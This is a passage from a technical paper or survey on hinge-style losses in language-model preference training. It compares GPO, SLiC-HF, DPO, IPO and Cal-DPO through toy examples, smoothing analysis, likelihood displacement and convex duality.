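Minimizing the linear expansion can give a different policy from minimizing the hinge loss itself, as in the toy problem that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used for IPO. In its three comparisons, y₁ beats y₂ and y₃, and y₂ beats y₃, and π_ref makes all three responses equally likely. The average gap is two thirds of the difference between the logits of y₁ and y₃, so the expanded hinge loss falls without limit as that difference grows, and the policy ends up producing y₁ every time. The actual hinge loss with β = 1 reaches zero at logits of 1, 0 and −1, which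 correspond to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

The constant β also has a different role here. While all pairs are on the slope, β scales the gradient without changing its direction, much like a learning rate. It also sets the position of the kink. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a software library for preference training, accordingly describes β under its hinge option as the reciprocal of the margin.

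The expansion can also fail for a loss that is smooth everywhere, so the kink in the GPO hinge is not the reason it fails there. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) constructs losses that are straight lines with slope −1 between z = −1 and z = 1 and continue as smooth curves outside that range. One example has two continuous derivatives everywhere. With suitable constants, its slope beyond z = 1 is −(1 − (z − 1)³), so the loss falls until z = 2 and then rises. Its target is therefore z = 2, but its curvature ratio is zero and its expansion gives an infinite target.

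Mohri and Zhong deliberately made the loss linear around zero, because this gives a stronger guarantee that a low loss means few classification errors. The logistic loss has a weaker guarantee because it is most sharply curved at zero. Mohri and Zhong have this backwards when they attribute the weaker guarantee to "vanishing curvature" near zero. The same curvature supplies the quadratic penalty in the local expansion, so a loss that is linear around zero has the stronger guarantee but no such penalty.

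### When the kink is at the reference policy

With a margin of zero, the loss is max(0, −βρ), which is Cho's hinge with γ = β. Its kink is at the starting point, z = 0, where the slope in z changes from −1 to 0. The expansion fails in this case because the loss has no derivative there, so the linear term has no coefficient.

At the kink, the loss has a range of subgradients instead of a derivative. A subgradient of a convex function at a point is the slope of a line that touches the function there and never rises above it. At this kink, every number from −1 to 0 is a subgradient. Because zero is included, the kink is a minimum, so no policy can have a lower loss than the reference policy.

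Software that computes gradients must still return a single number at the kink. If it returns zero, the gradient vanishes on every pair and the model never changes. If it returns −1 or −½, the first step raises some gaps and may lower others, since all pairs share the same weights. Later steps then only raise the lowered gaps back to zero. Two implementations of the same formula could therefore give different results. Random noise during training could also move some pairs off the kink, but the loss would only bring the lowered gaps back to zero.

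Tang and colleagues require f'(0) to be negative, which excludes the zero-margin hinge from the GPO family. Moving the hinge's kink any distance to the right satisfies the condition, because the slope at zero is then −1. The curvature ratio is zero whatever the margin. The local expansion is therefore the same for a tiny margin, where the policy can hardly move before the loss goes flat, as for a margin of 100.

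### When each pair has its own kink

SLiC-HF's ranking term, max(0, δ − ℓ), does not contain the reference policy. Since ℓ = ℓ_ref + ρ, we can rewrite it as

max(0, (δ − ℓ_ref) − ρ)

As a function of the gap, this loss is a hinge whose margin, δ − ℓ_ref, differs from pair to pair. With δ = 1, a pair with ℓ_ref = −3 has a margin of 4. A pair with ℓ_ref = +3 has a margin of −2, so it starts on the flat part and its gap can fall by 2 before the loss becomes positive. A pair with ℓ_ref = 1 starts on the kink.

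So there is no single function f to expand at zero. Near the start, the average loss is a constant minus the gaps of the pairs that start on the slope. The remaining pairs contribute nothing, and no pair contributes a quadratic term. If ℓ_ref is roughly normal, with the standard deviation of about 47 that Yang and colleagues measured, a little under half of the pairs would start on the slope, and fewer than 2% would start within one unit of the kink.

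A smooth loss without π_ref does have a quadratic term for each pair, but the term's strength varies between pairs. For log(1 + e^(−ℓ)), the curvature ratio at the starting point is σ(ℓ_ref), which is 0.05 for ℓ_ref = −3 and 0.95 for ℓ_ref = +3. The quadratic term therefore strongly restrains pairs that the reference policy already ranks correctly and hardly restrains those it ranks wrongly.

The kink in Cho's hinge is at ρ = (γ/β − 1)ℓ_ref, so its location depends on the pair in the same way whenever γ and β differ. Cho notes that when γ = 0, nothing in the loss limits how far the new model can move from the reference policy, even if it started there. Any limit has to come from outside the ranking loss, as with the likelihood term in SLiC-HF.

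### Does rounding off the kink restore the penalty?

One common repair replaces the hinge with the softplus hinge,

f_k(z) = (1/k) log(1 + exp(k(1 − z))),

where a larger k gives a sharper bend. This function has derivatives of every order, and its largest distance from the hinge is 0.693/k, at z = 1. Luo, Qiao and Zhang (2021), in *Learning with Smooth Hinge Losses*, give general formulas for the derivatives of such functions. At z = 0 they yield a slope of −e^k/(1 + e^k) and a curvature ratio of

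k/(1 + e^k)

The ratio is 0.27 for k = 1, 0.03 for k = 5 and 0.0005 for k = 10. It peaks at about 0.28 near k = 1.3, so no choice of k brings it much above half the ratio of the logistic loss. The closer the softplus hinge is to the real hinge, the weaker the penalty in its expansion. With k = 10, the target is z ≈ 2,200, although the loss is almost flat by z = 2.

Multiplying f_k(βρ) by k gives the logistic loss with β replaced by kβ and a constant offset of k. The softplus hinge is therefore the ODPO loss of Amini and colleagues with the same offset for every pair.

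Other ways of rounding the kink give quite different ratios. Luo and colleagues propose two smooth hinges of their own, with a parameter σ that sets the width of the bend. One uses the normal distribution. The other is

½(1 − z) + ½√((1 − z)² + σ²)

The table compares the curvature ratios at z = 0, with the softplus hinge at k = 1/σ.

| Width σ | Softplus hinge | Normal-distribution hinge | Square-root hinge |
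|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.000007 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | below 10⁻²¹ | 0.005 |

At σ = 0.2, all three functions stay within 0.14 of the hinge for every z, so we would expect them to train similar models. But the curvature ratio of the softplus hinge is about 4,500 times that of the normal-distribution hinge. The curvature ratio therefore cannot measure how strongly a loss holds a policy in place, because it varies this much among nearly identical losses.

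To explain the variation, we can view smoothing as shifting the hinge's kink at random and averaging the resulting losses, which is called convolution with a density. *Superquantiles at Work* (2022) shows that this is equivalent to the other classical method, infimal convolution, which replaces each value of a function by the solution of a small minimisation problem. The hinge's slope jumps from −1 to 0 at the kink. Random shifts spread this jump out, so the curvature of the smoothed loss at any point equals the probability density of the kink landing there.

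The curvature at z = 0 is therefore the density of shifts by exactly one margin to the left. Such shifts are rare when the smoothing is narrow, and how rare depends on the tail of the chosen distribution. The softplus hinge corresponds to a logistic distribution, which has a much heavier tail than the normal distribution. The logistic loss is a zero-margin hinge smoothed in this way, with k = 1. Its shifts are centred on the reference policy, so its curvature is greatest at the point of expansion. As that loss is sharpened, the ratio equals k/2 and grows without limit, whereas sharpening a hinge with a margin of 1 drives the ratio to zero.

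### The Moreau envelope

Infimal convolution with a quadratic gives the Moreau envelope. For a function f and a width γ > 0, unrelated to Cho's γ, it is

env(z) = min over u of [ f(u) + (u − z)²/(2γ) ]

The envelope's value at z is the best compromise between making f(u) small and keeping u close to z. According to the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), the envelope of any convex function is differentiable everywhere, and its slope never changes abruptly. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) gives the slope as (z − u)/γ, where u is the minimising point.

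For the hinge, u has three possible positions. If z is at least 1, the loss is already zero and u = z. If z is less than 1 but within γ of it, the best choice is the kink itself, u = 1. If z is further away, u = z + γ. Substituting these values gives the three pieces of the envelope:

- 0, for z ≥ 1
- (1 − z)²/(2γ), for 1 − γ < z < 1
- 1 − z − γ/2, for z ≤ 1 − γ

The curvature is 1/γ on the middle piece and zero on the other two. In terms of random shifts, the kink's position is uniformly distributed between 1 − γ and 1.

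If γ is less than 1, the starting point z = 0 is on the straight piece, where the slope is −1 and the curvature ratio is 0. If γ is greater than 1, it is on the curved piece, where the slope is −1/γ and the curvature is 1/γ, so the ratio is 1. The ratio jumps from 0 to 1 as the width γ passes the margin and does not change after that. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* notes that the envelope tends to the minimum of f as γ grows. For the hinge, that minimum is 0, so the loss becomes almost flat while the ratio stays at 1.

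*A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) presents the γ = 1 version as the canonical smoothed hinge. In this version, the straight and curved pieces meet at the reference policy, z = 0. The slope there is −1, but the second derivative doesn't exist because the curvature is 0 on one side and 1 on the other. The quadratic term of the expansion is therefore undefined even with this standard smoothing.

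For γ > 1 the expansion does give the right target. Around z = 0 the envelope is the truncated quadratic loss divided by 2γ, and both have their target at z = 1. But such wide smoothing changes the loss substantially. Luo and colleagues are right that the truncated quadratic is not an approximation to the hinge and leads to a different model, although Tang and colleagues describe it as a smooth approximation. The gap between the two losses grows as z falls below 0. At z = −5 the hinge is 6 and the truncated quadratic is 36, and the truncated quadratic has no parameter that would bring it closer to the hinge.

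The truncated quadratic has curvature from its target back to the reference policy and beyond, so further smoothing does not change its curvature ratio. *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) shows that its Moreau envelope is the same function multiplied by a constant, which makes the ratio 1 at every smoothing width.

With a zero margin, the choice of smoothing determines whether training starts at all. The softplus version has a slope of −½ at the reference policy, so every pair contributes to the gradient from the first step. The Moreau envelope of the same hinge has a slope of zero there at every smoothing width, because taking the envelope does not move a function's minimum. The model still never leaves its starting point, and this no longer depends on which subgradient the software uses.

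For a hinge with a margin of 1, narrow smoothing removes the kink, which improves the provable convergence rates, and leaves the gradient on a new pair almost unchanged. Smoothing wide enough to give the Moreau envelope a quadratic term at π_ref weakens that gradient from the start. With γ = 2, the slope is −½ at z = 0 and −¼ at z = ½, while the ordinary hinge has a slope of −1 at both points.

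## What keeps a hinge-trained model close to its reference policy?

On the three-response toy problem, the local expansion predicts a policy that produces y₁ every time, but training with the hinge loss stops well short of that. What stops it is the last term of the exact formula

max(0, 1 − z) = (1 − z) + max(0, z − 1)

The first part is a constant push towards larger gaps, and the second is a penalty on overshoot that cancels the push once a pair has passed its margin.

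The hinge loss's penalty for a large gap can cancel the gradient that widens the gap but never exceed it, so a pair whose gap is already too large is not pulled back towards π_ref. The squared loss does pull it back, and more strongly the further the gap is past its target. Under the hinge loss, a pair can overshoot even after its own gradient has vanished, because training on other pairs changes the same weights. The loss pulls the pair back only if the data also contain the opposite preference for it.

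Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, split the logistic loss of DPO in an equally exact way. For a single pair their result amounts to

log(1 + e^(−z)) = log 2 − z/2 + log cosh(z/2), with cosh t = (e^t + e^(−t))/2

The last term is the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability σ(z). Near zero it is about z²/8, the quadratic term of the local expansion. As z grows, it becomes nearly linear and its slope approaches ½, which would cancel the push. The slope never reaches ½, so DPO keeps raising the gap of a pair with unanimous labels.

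### The toy problem, step by step

In the toy problem, y₁ beats y₂ and y₃, and y₂ beats y₃. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the logits equal the implicit rewards up to a shared constant. Suppose the logits start at (0, 0, 0) and follow gradient flow, which moves them continuously in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest.

Under the hinge loss, all three pairs start below the margin of 1, so each contributes to the gradient. The logit of y₁ rises at a rate of 2/3, since y₁ wins two of the three comparisons, and the logit of y₃ falls at the same rate. The logit of y₂ stays fixed because its win and its loss cancel. At time 0.75 the logits are (½, 0, −½), the gap between y₁ and y₃ reaches 1, and that pair stops contributing to the gradient. The other two pairs continue to move the logits of y₁ and y₃ at half the earlier rate until time 2.25, when the logits are (1, 0,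 −1) and every pair has reached its margin. The gap between y₁ and y₃ is then 2, so the linear part of that pair's loss is −1 and the overshoot penalty adds 1, which brings the loss to 0.

IPO's target for all three gaps is 1, but they cannot all equal 1 because the third is the sum of the other two. Its loss is smallest when the gaps are 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3.

| Loss | Final logits | Final probabilities | KL divergence from π_ref |
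|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (IPO) | (2/3, 0, −2/3) | 0.56, 0.29, 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Hinge | (1, 0, −1) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Logistic (DPO) | none, the differences grow forever | approaching 1, 0, 0 | approaching 1.10 |

DPO passes the hinge's stopping point at about time 4.9 but does not give y₁ a probability of 99% until roughly time 300. If the run ended early, DPO's policy would look much like the other two.

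Tang and colleagues trained policies on this problem with all six losses in their family. With β = 1, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses converged to always producing y₁, while the hinge, squared and truncated quadratic losses kept the policy closer to uniform. They conclude that the second group does not allow the policy to deviate from π_ref on individual responses. For the hinge, this describes where training stopped, but the loss itself allows much larger deviations.

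### Zero loss at any distance

The logits (10, 0, −10) also have zero hinge loss. They give y₁ a probability of 99.995%, which is nearly as far from uniform as a policy can be. The loss is zero whenever the logit of y₁ exceeds that of y₂ by at least 1 and the logit of y₂ exceeds that of y₃ by at least 1. Of all these policies, the one at (1, 0, −1) has the smallest KL divergence from π_ref, because widening either difference increases the divergence, but its loss is the same as that of the others.

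Training ended there because it began at π_ref and moved in small steps. A single gradient step with a step size of 15 would have moved the policy from the reference to (10, 0, −10), and it would have stayed there under the hinge loss. IPO would have returned it to (2/3, 0, −2/3), its only minimiser. An optimiser with momentum, which averages recent gradients, also moves a little past the kink before stopping. With the hinge loss, the final policy therefore depends partly on settings that people usually regard as details of optimisation.

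The equivalence that Tang and colleagues prove between preference training and RLHF is weaker for the hinge loss, because their theorem concerns "the global minimizer" of the loss and the hinge has infinitely many here. Rewards of (1, 0, −1) and of (10, 0, −10) both minimise the hinge loss, but each gives a different KL-regularised policy, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them training will find. How closely the KL penalty holds a policy to the reference depends on the size of the rewards, and the hinge sets a minimum for reward differences but no maximum.

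On separable data, a support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin because it penalizes large weights, and so picks the zero-loss solution with the smallest weights. Tang and colleagues also write that the hinge finds this boundary, but the GPO hinge has no such penalty, so the result does not carry over.

### Responses that nobody compared

Suppose the toy problem has a fourth response, y₄, that is not compared with any other. If all four responses start out equally likely, gradient flow leaves the logit of y₄ at zero, and its probability falls from 25% to 20% as y₁ gains. But the hinge loss would still be zero if the logit of y₄ were 10, which would give y₄ 99.98% of the probability. The logit of y₄ stays at zero because each response has its own logit and the loss doesn't depend on this one. In a language model, all responses share weights, so training on the compared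 responses also moves the others, and the loss doesn't measure that movement.

*The Importance of Online Data* proves that IPO has the same weakness. However, IPO sets the ratio between two compared responses, while the hinge only bounds it from one side.

Guo and colleagues propose extending the penalty to unlabelled responses. In their split of the logistic loss, the penalty log cosh(z/2) has the same value for z and −z, so one can compute it for any two responses without knowing which is better. They show that if the penalty covers every possible response, and an optimal policy exists, the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) equals the same constant C for all unlabelled responses. The ratio is above C for labelled responses that did better than average and below C for those that did worse. Labelled responses are normally a tiny share of what a language model might write, so C will be close to 1 unless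 the labelled responses gain a great deal of probability.

There are too many possible responses to enumerate, so Guo and colleagues treat all the unlabelled ones as a single "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled ones. The ratio of the hyper response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference policy stays close to 1. Comparing a labelled response with the hyper response therefore amounts to penalising changes in the labelled response's probability.

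The hinge loss can't be extended in the same way. Its penalty on overshoot applies only when the preferred response is ahead, so it depends on the label and is undefined for an unlabelled pair. One could add the penalty of Guo and colleagues to a hinge loss, but it would be a new term rather than an extension of an existing one.

### When both probabilities fall

A loss that depends only on the gap lets both probabilities in a pair fall. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when training lowers both. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π(y_w) and log π(y_l) with respect to the model's weights. For a pair on the slope of the GPO hinge, one small gradient step of size η changes the log-probabilities by about

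Δ log π(y_w) ≈ ηβ ( |g_w|² − g_w·g_l )

Δ log π(y_l) ≈ ηβ ( g_w·g_l − |g_l|² )

The inner product g_w·g_l measures how much a step that raises one response also raises the other. The preferred response loses probability if this product is larger than |g_w|², and the rejected response gains probability if it is larger than |g_l|². Both cannot happen at once, and the gap between the two responses grows in every case. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. They observed that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, which makes a fall in both probabilities the more likely outcome.

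The same formulas hold for DPO with an extra factor, σ(−z), which shrinks as the gap grows. For the hinge, this factor is 1 before the kink and 0 after it. Every loss that depends only on the gap moves a given pair in the same direction, and the choice of loss affects only how fast and for how long the pair moves.

If |g_w|² = 1, |g_l|² = 4 and g_w·g_l = 1.5, each unit increase in the gap lowers log π(y_w) by 0.25 and log π(y_l) by 1.25. If the gradients stayed at these values, a hinge with β = 1 would stop after the preferred response had lost 22% of its probability. With β = 0.1 the margin is ten times as wide, and the response would lose 92%. The hinge limits this fall by stopping at the margin, but does not counteract it before then. DPO has no stopping point on unanimous pairs, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes it as tending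 to take both probabilities to zero.

The inner product is large when the two responses resemble each other. Yuan and colleagues prove in a simplified model that it is negative when each response is a single token, and the probabilities then move apart as intended. When the responses differ only in one word in the middle, the tokens before that word keep their probability, the differing word becomes more probable in the preferred response, and every shared token after it becomes less probable. This proof assumes that the model gives the shared ending a higher probability after the preferred word than after the rejected one.

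Suppose the vocabulary has two words, equally likely where the two responses differ, and the model gives each later token a probability of 90% after the preferred word and 80% after the rejected one. By their formula, each later token then loses 0.02 in log-probability for every 1 the differing word gains, so the losses outweigh the gain when the shared ending is longer than 50 tokens.

Yuan and colleagues checked the pattern by training Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on a dataset of human-rated summaries. The log-probabilities of both responses tended to fall under DPO, but the preferred response's log-probability rose steadily under losses with a likelihood term, including SLiC-HF.

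Training can do harm when it lowers the probability of preferred responses, because the lost probability moves to other responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a case from Razin and colleagues, who named this effect likelihood displacement. Gemma-2B-it at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. DPO training moved probability away from refusals, and the model could then comply. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) cites a related finding by Ren and Sutherland that pushing down rejected responses concentrates probability on outputs the model was already confident in.

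The proposed remedies address different parts of the problem. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) removes common tokens from the preference score to reduce the overlap between the two gradients. *AdaDPO* (2026) corrects for an asymmetry caused by the logarithm. If the preferred response has probability 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the loss is five times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected probability as to an equal change in the preferred one. The hinge loss has the same asymmetry because it also uses log-probabilities.

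Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, add a penalty on the total probability of the pair. In their example, the reference policy gives three responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the data say only that B beats A. With β = 1, the hinge loss reaches zero at 0.23, 0.47 and 0.30. It also does so at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, where the response that nobody looked at has gained most. The penalty is

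λ ( log [ (π(y_w) + π(y_l)) / (π_ref(y_w) + π_ref(y_l)) ] )²

The penalty is zero for the first outcome and positive for the second. For long responses, Im and colleagues replace the probabilities with per-token averages. They tested the penalty with DPO and SimPO, and report a relative gain of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They did not test it with a hinge loss, although its formula does not depend on the ranking loss.

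After DPO training, most tokens had a log-ratio to the reference policy between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest log-ratio in a response was typically near −10. A few tokens therefore account for much of the fall in a response's total probability.

### Cal-DPO's targets

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, fix the level of each response directly. They add two squared terms to the logistic loss:

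( log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − 1/(2β) )² + ( log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] + 1/(2β) )²

Cal-DPO, a method from Xiao and colleagues, aims for the preferred response to gain 1/(2β) in log-probability and the rejected one to lose as much. In their runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the preferred response's implicit reward fell below zero under DPO but stayed positive and kept rising under Cal-DPO. Xiao and colleagues say the idea carries over to SLiC.

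Write S for the sum of the two log-ratios. The two added terms then equal

½(ρ − 1/β)² + ½S²

The first part is the IPO loss, up to a constant factor. The second penalizes the quantity that pairwise losses do not depend on. The target for the gap, 1/β, is also where the GPO hinge becomes flat. If we add these squared terms to that hinge, both are minimized at the same point, and the squared terms alone determine where a single pair settles. The hinge only speeds up the approach when the gap is below 1/β. The combined loss pulls back pairs whose gap exceeds 1/β and has a quadratic term at π_ref, which removes the hinge's difficulties but also most of the differences between the hinge and IPO.

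The targets are not always attainable. In the toy problem with β = 1, the log-probability of y₁ should rise by ½, that of y₃ should fall by ½, and that of y₂, which wins once and loses once, should stay unchanged. The resulting probabilities would add up to 1.085. This is less of a problem for language models, because long texts have tiny probabilities and so there is more room to raise them.

### Stored pairs and the model's own samples

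RLHF charges for KL divergence on responses that the current policy produces. Preference training uses stored responses, drawn from some other distribution μ. To see what the difference does, write a(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so that ρ is the difference between two values of a. The gradient of the KL divergence is

∇KL(π, π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ a(y) ∇log π(y) ]

For the squared gap of two responses, the gradient of ½ρ² is

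( a(y₁) − a(y₂) ) ( ∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂) )

Multiplying this out gives four products. If y₁ and y₂ are independent samples from π, the two mixed products average to zero, because ∇log π(y) averages to zero under π. The other two each average to ∇KL, which gives the corrected identity of Tang and colleagues. With stored responses, the mixed products do not average to zero, and the other two are averaged over the stored responses instead of samples from π.

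Tang and colleagues also note that ½E[ρ²] is the variance of a(y) when the two responses are independent draws. The quadratic penalty therefore measures how much the log-ratios differ across the stored responses. If training lowered all of them by the same amount, the variance would be zero, no matter how much probability had moved to other texts.

They illustrate the difference between the squared penalty and the KL divergence with a policy that produces numbers. The density of π_ref has three narrow peaks, at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and standard deviations of 0.1. The trained policy has one parameter, c, which shifts the whole density sideways. They drew the stored data from three still narrower peaks at random positions. Both penalties are zero at c = 0, but the squared penalty had other local minima, some of them far from c = 0. Gradient descent on the squared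 penalty can settle in one of these while the KL divergence stays high.

A simpler choice of stored data shows why. Suppose half the stored responses lie close to 0 and half close to 0.8, and shift the policy by c = 0.8. Its peaks are then at 0, 0.8 and 1.6. The first two cover the stored data almost as well as the old ones did, with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 in place of 0.4 and 0.3. The log-ratio gaps between stored responses are at most 0.58, and ½E[ρ²] is only 0.08. With β = 1, the hinge's penalty on overshoot is zero because no gap reaches 1. But the third peak is where π_ref has almost no density, so the KL divergence is about 9.6.

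Training starts at c = 0, where the two penalties agree, and Tang and colleagues expect this to help in practice. Their measurements on language models support this expectation only while the policy stays close to π_ref.

Sampling fresh pairs from the current policy would fix the quadratic penalty but not the hinge's, because the identity depends on the square. The hinge's penalty on overshoot is zero until some gap exceeds 1/β, whichever distribution the responses come from, while the KL divergence is positive as soon as the policy differs from the reference.

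### What the likelihood term in SLiC-HF adds

SLiC-HF does not leave the restraint to the ranking loss. If the targets of its likelihood term, −λ log π(y_t), came from the reference policy itself, the average of the term would be

λ ( H + KL(π_ref, π) ),

where H is the entropy of π_ref, which training cannot change. The term would then be lowest at π = π_ref and would rise in every direction away from it.

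In the toy problem, the SLiC-HF ranking term with δ = 1 coincides with the GPO hinge because the reference policy is uniform. When the regularisation targets are drawn from π_ref, the two policies no longer have equal loss, since KL(π_ref, π) is 0.31 at (1, 0, −1) and 8.9 at (10, 0, −10). For any positive λ up to 1, the complete loss has a unique minimiser at (1, 0, −1), where gradient flow stopped without the regularisation term. A λ above 1 moves the minimiser closer to π_ref. The objective now determines the final policy, which previously depended on the starting point and the step size.

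The divergence in the likelihood term takes its two arguments in the opposite order from RLHF's, so it penalizes a policy heavily for abandoning what the reference policy used to write but only lightly for taking up something strange. Suppose a policy behaves like π_ref half the time and otherwise writes one particular text to which π_ref gives a log-probability of −100. RLHF's divergence is then about 49, while the likelihood term's is 0.69 and would be no larger if the text were even less probable under π_ref.

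Zhao and colleagues did not simply sample their targets from π_ref. One option they used, human-written summaries, is similar, since the reference policy had learned from them. The other, the best of the model's own eight candidates, pulls the policy towards better candidates and away from π_ref. If the target in the toy problem were always y₁, the likelihood term would drive the probability of y₁ towards 1, and the loss would have no minimiser. The choice of target hardly affected their results. A ranking model ranked the trained model's summaries above human ones 86.2% of the time with human-written targets and 85.5% with the best candidates. These win rates measure quality according to the ranking model, and a policy can do well on them even if it is some distance from π_ref.

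The term also counteracts the joint fall in probability. Yuan and colleagues treat the case where the target is the preferred response itself. Before the kink, log π(y_w) then rises as long as

g_w·g_l ≤ (1 + λ) |g_w|²

In the numerical example above, with an inner product of 1.5 and |g_w|² = 1, any λ over ½ satisfies the condition. Once ℓ exceeds δ, only the likelihood term acts. In this example it raises the rejected response faster than the preferred one, so ℓ drops below δ and the ranking term acts again. ℓ therefore stays near δ while both probabilities rise. If the likelihood term's target is a text other than y_w, its effect on y_w depends on how similar the two texts are, and the condition no longer applies.

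Adding a likelihood term may not be the best way to prevent displacement. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Razin and colleagues found that removing pairs whose two responses have very similar internal representations can be more effective.

In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the likelihood term did not restrain the model enough. When they trained directly on human comparisons of summaries that other models had written, the ranking loss fell as expected, but the model's summaries kept getting longer without leveling off. At the checkpoint they selected, the summaries averaged 41 words, up from 24 before this stage of training. Training on the model's own ranked candidates, with the same kind of likelihood term, converged reliably. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the other models' summaries were too unlike what their own model would write.

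## Which tools of convex analysis still work?

The local expansion depends on curvature at the starting point, and the hinge loss has none there. Convex analysis uses slopes instead, and its results hold even at kinks. How much we can prove with it depends on how the gap responds to the model's parameters. If the gap is linear in them, we can describe the trained policy almost completely. For a neural network, we can still prove that training approaches a point where the loss has stopped falling, but we learn little about where that point is.

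### Slopes at the kink

The subgradients of the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) are:

- −1 only, for z < 1
- every number from −1 to 0, for z = 1
- 0 only, for z > 1

A point minimises a convex function exactly when zero is a subgradient there, which means that the graph touches a horizontal line at that point and never drops below the line. On a pair with unanimous labels, every z ≥ 1 meets this condition.

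Now suppose that 73% of people prefer y_w and the data contain both verdicts in that proportion. The expected loss is

0.73 max(0, 1 − z) + 0.27 max(0, 1 + z)

The loss has slope −0.46 between z = −1 and z = 1, and slope 0.27 above z = 1. The subgradients at z = 1 are all the numbers from −0.46 to 0.27, including zero, so the minimum is at z = 1, even though the slope is not close to zero on either side. Near the minimum of a smooth loss, the gradient shrinks, so gradient steps get shorter even at a fixed learning rate. Here the gradient does not shrink, so with a fixed learning rate z keeps jumping back and forth across the kink. It settles only if the learning rate falls.

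A kink can also keep a policy at its starting point. In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) train against the worst case when the true preference rate for a pair may differ from the recorded one by up to r. The worst case adds exactly r|z| to the expected logistic loss, because log σ(z) − log σ(−z) = z. The function |z| has its kink at z = 0, the reference policy, where its subgradients range from −1 to 1.

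If a fraction η of people prefer y₁, the expected logistic loss has slope ½ − η at zero. For this pair alone, the optimal policy stays at the reference whenever η is within r of one half. With r = 0.1, a 55% majority therefore has no effect, and a 73% majority moves z to 0.53, compared with 1 without the term r|z|. This term only sets a threshold that the evidence must exceed, whereas the zero-margin hinge prevents any learning. It also restrains the policy without any curvature at the starting point.

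### When the gap is linear in the parameters

A log-linear policy makes the probability of a response proportional to exp(θ·ψ(y)). Here ψ(y) is a fixed list of numbers that describe the response, called its features, and θ is the list of adjustable parameters. Let θ_ref be the parameters of the reference policy. As Li and colleagues note, the normalising constants cancel in the gap, which leaves

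ρ = (θ − θ_ref)·d, with d = ψ(y_w) − ψ(y_l)

The quantity 1 − βρ is then linear in θ, and the hinge of a linear function is convex. The average loss over any fixed set of pairs is therefore convex in θ, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global minimum.

Many policies may still share the lowest loss. A squared penalty on the distance from θ_ref removes this ambiguity. Writing v for θ − θ_ref, the problem becomes

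minimise (1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − β v·d_i) + (λ/2)|v|²

where n is the number of pairs and λ is the weight of the penalty (not of the likelihood term in SLiC-HF). The objective is now strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimiser.

To see what that minimiser looks like, write the hinge as a maximum:

max(0, 1 − z) = max over α in [0, 1] of α(1 − z)

The best α is 1 for z < 1 and 0 for z > 1. At z = 1 every α in the range does equally well, so −α runs through the subgradients of the hinge. With one weight α_i for each pair, we minimise over v and maximise over the weights. We may do these in either order, because the objective is convex in v and linear in the weights, and the weights have a bounded range. For fixed weights the best v is

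v = (β/(λn)) Σ α_i d_i

Substituting this gives the dual problem:

maximise (1/n) Σ α_i − (β²/(2λ)) |(1/n) Σ α_i d_i|², with every α_i between 0 and 1

The trained policy differs from the reference policy by a weighted sum of feature differences. Pairs short of the margin have weight 1, pairs exactly at the margin have a weight between 0 and 1, and pairs beyond it have weight 0.

For a single pair with |d| = 1 and β = 1, the dual objective is α − α²/(2λ) and the gap is α/λ. With λ = 2, the objective is still rising at α = 1, so the weight is 1 and the gap is 0.5. The penalty is strong enough to keep the gap below the margin of 1. With λ = 0.5, the best weight is 0.5 and the gap is 1. Reducing λ further lowers the weight but leaves the gap at 1. Under the logistic loss, the same pair has a gap of 0.22 for λ = 2, 0.67 for λ = 0.5 and 3.36 for λ = 0.01, and the gap grows without limit as λ goes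 to zero.

In the toy problem with three responses, the parameters are the three logits. For β = 1 and any λ up to 1/3, the minimiser is (1, 0, −1). The two comparisons between neighbours in the ranking each have weight 3λ, and the comparison of y₁ with y₃ has weight 0 because its gap is 2. Gradient flow without a penalty stopped at the same policy, but the penalty makes this policy the unique solution wherever training starts. Ordinary weight decay does not have this effect, because it pulls the parameters towards zero rather than θ_ref.

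When the problem is convex, a kink in the loss does not have to slow down the search for the minimum. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Semismooth Newton Augmented Lagrangian Method for Sparse Spectral Risk Optimization*, take a similar problem that penalizes the absolute values of the parameters instead of their squares, and solve it through its dual. They show that the original problem and its dual have the same optimal value for every convex loss that never decreases as a prediction gets worse, which includes the hinge. Because the hinge objective consists of linear pieces, the error of their method eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor at every iteration. The method needs a matrix with a row for every example and a column for every parameter, which rules it out for a model with billions of parameters.

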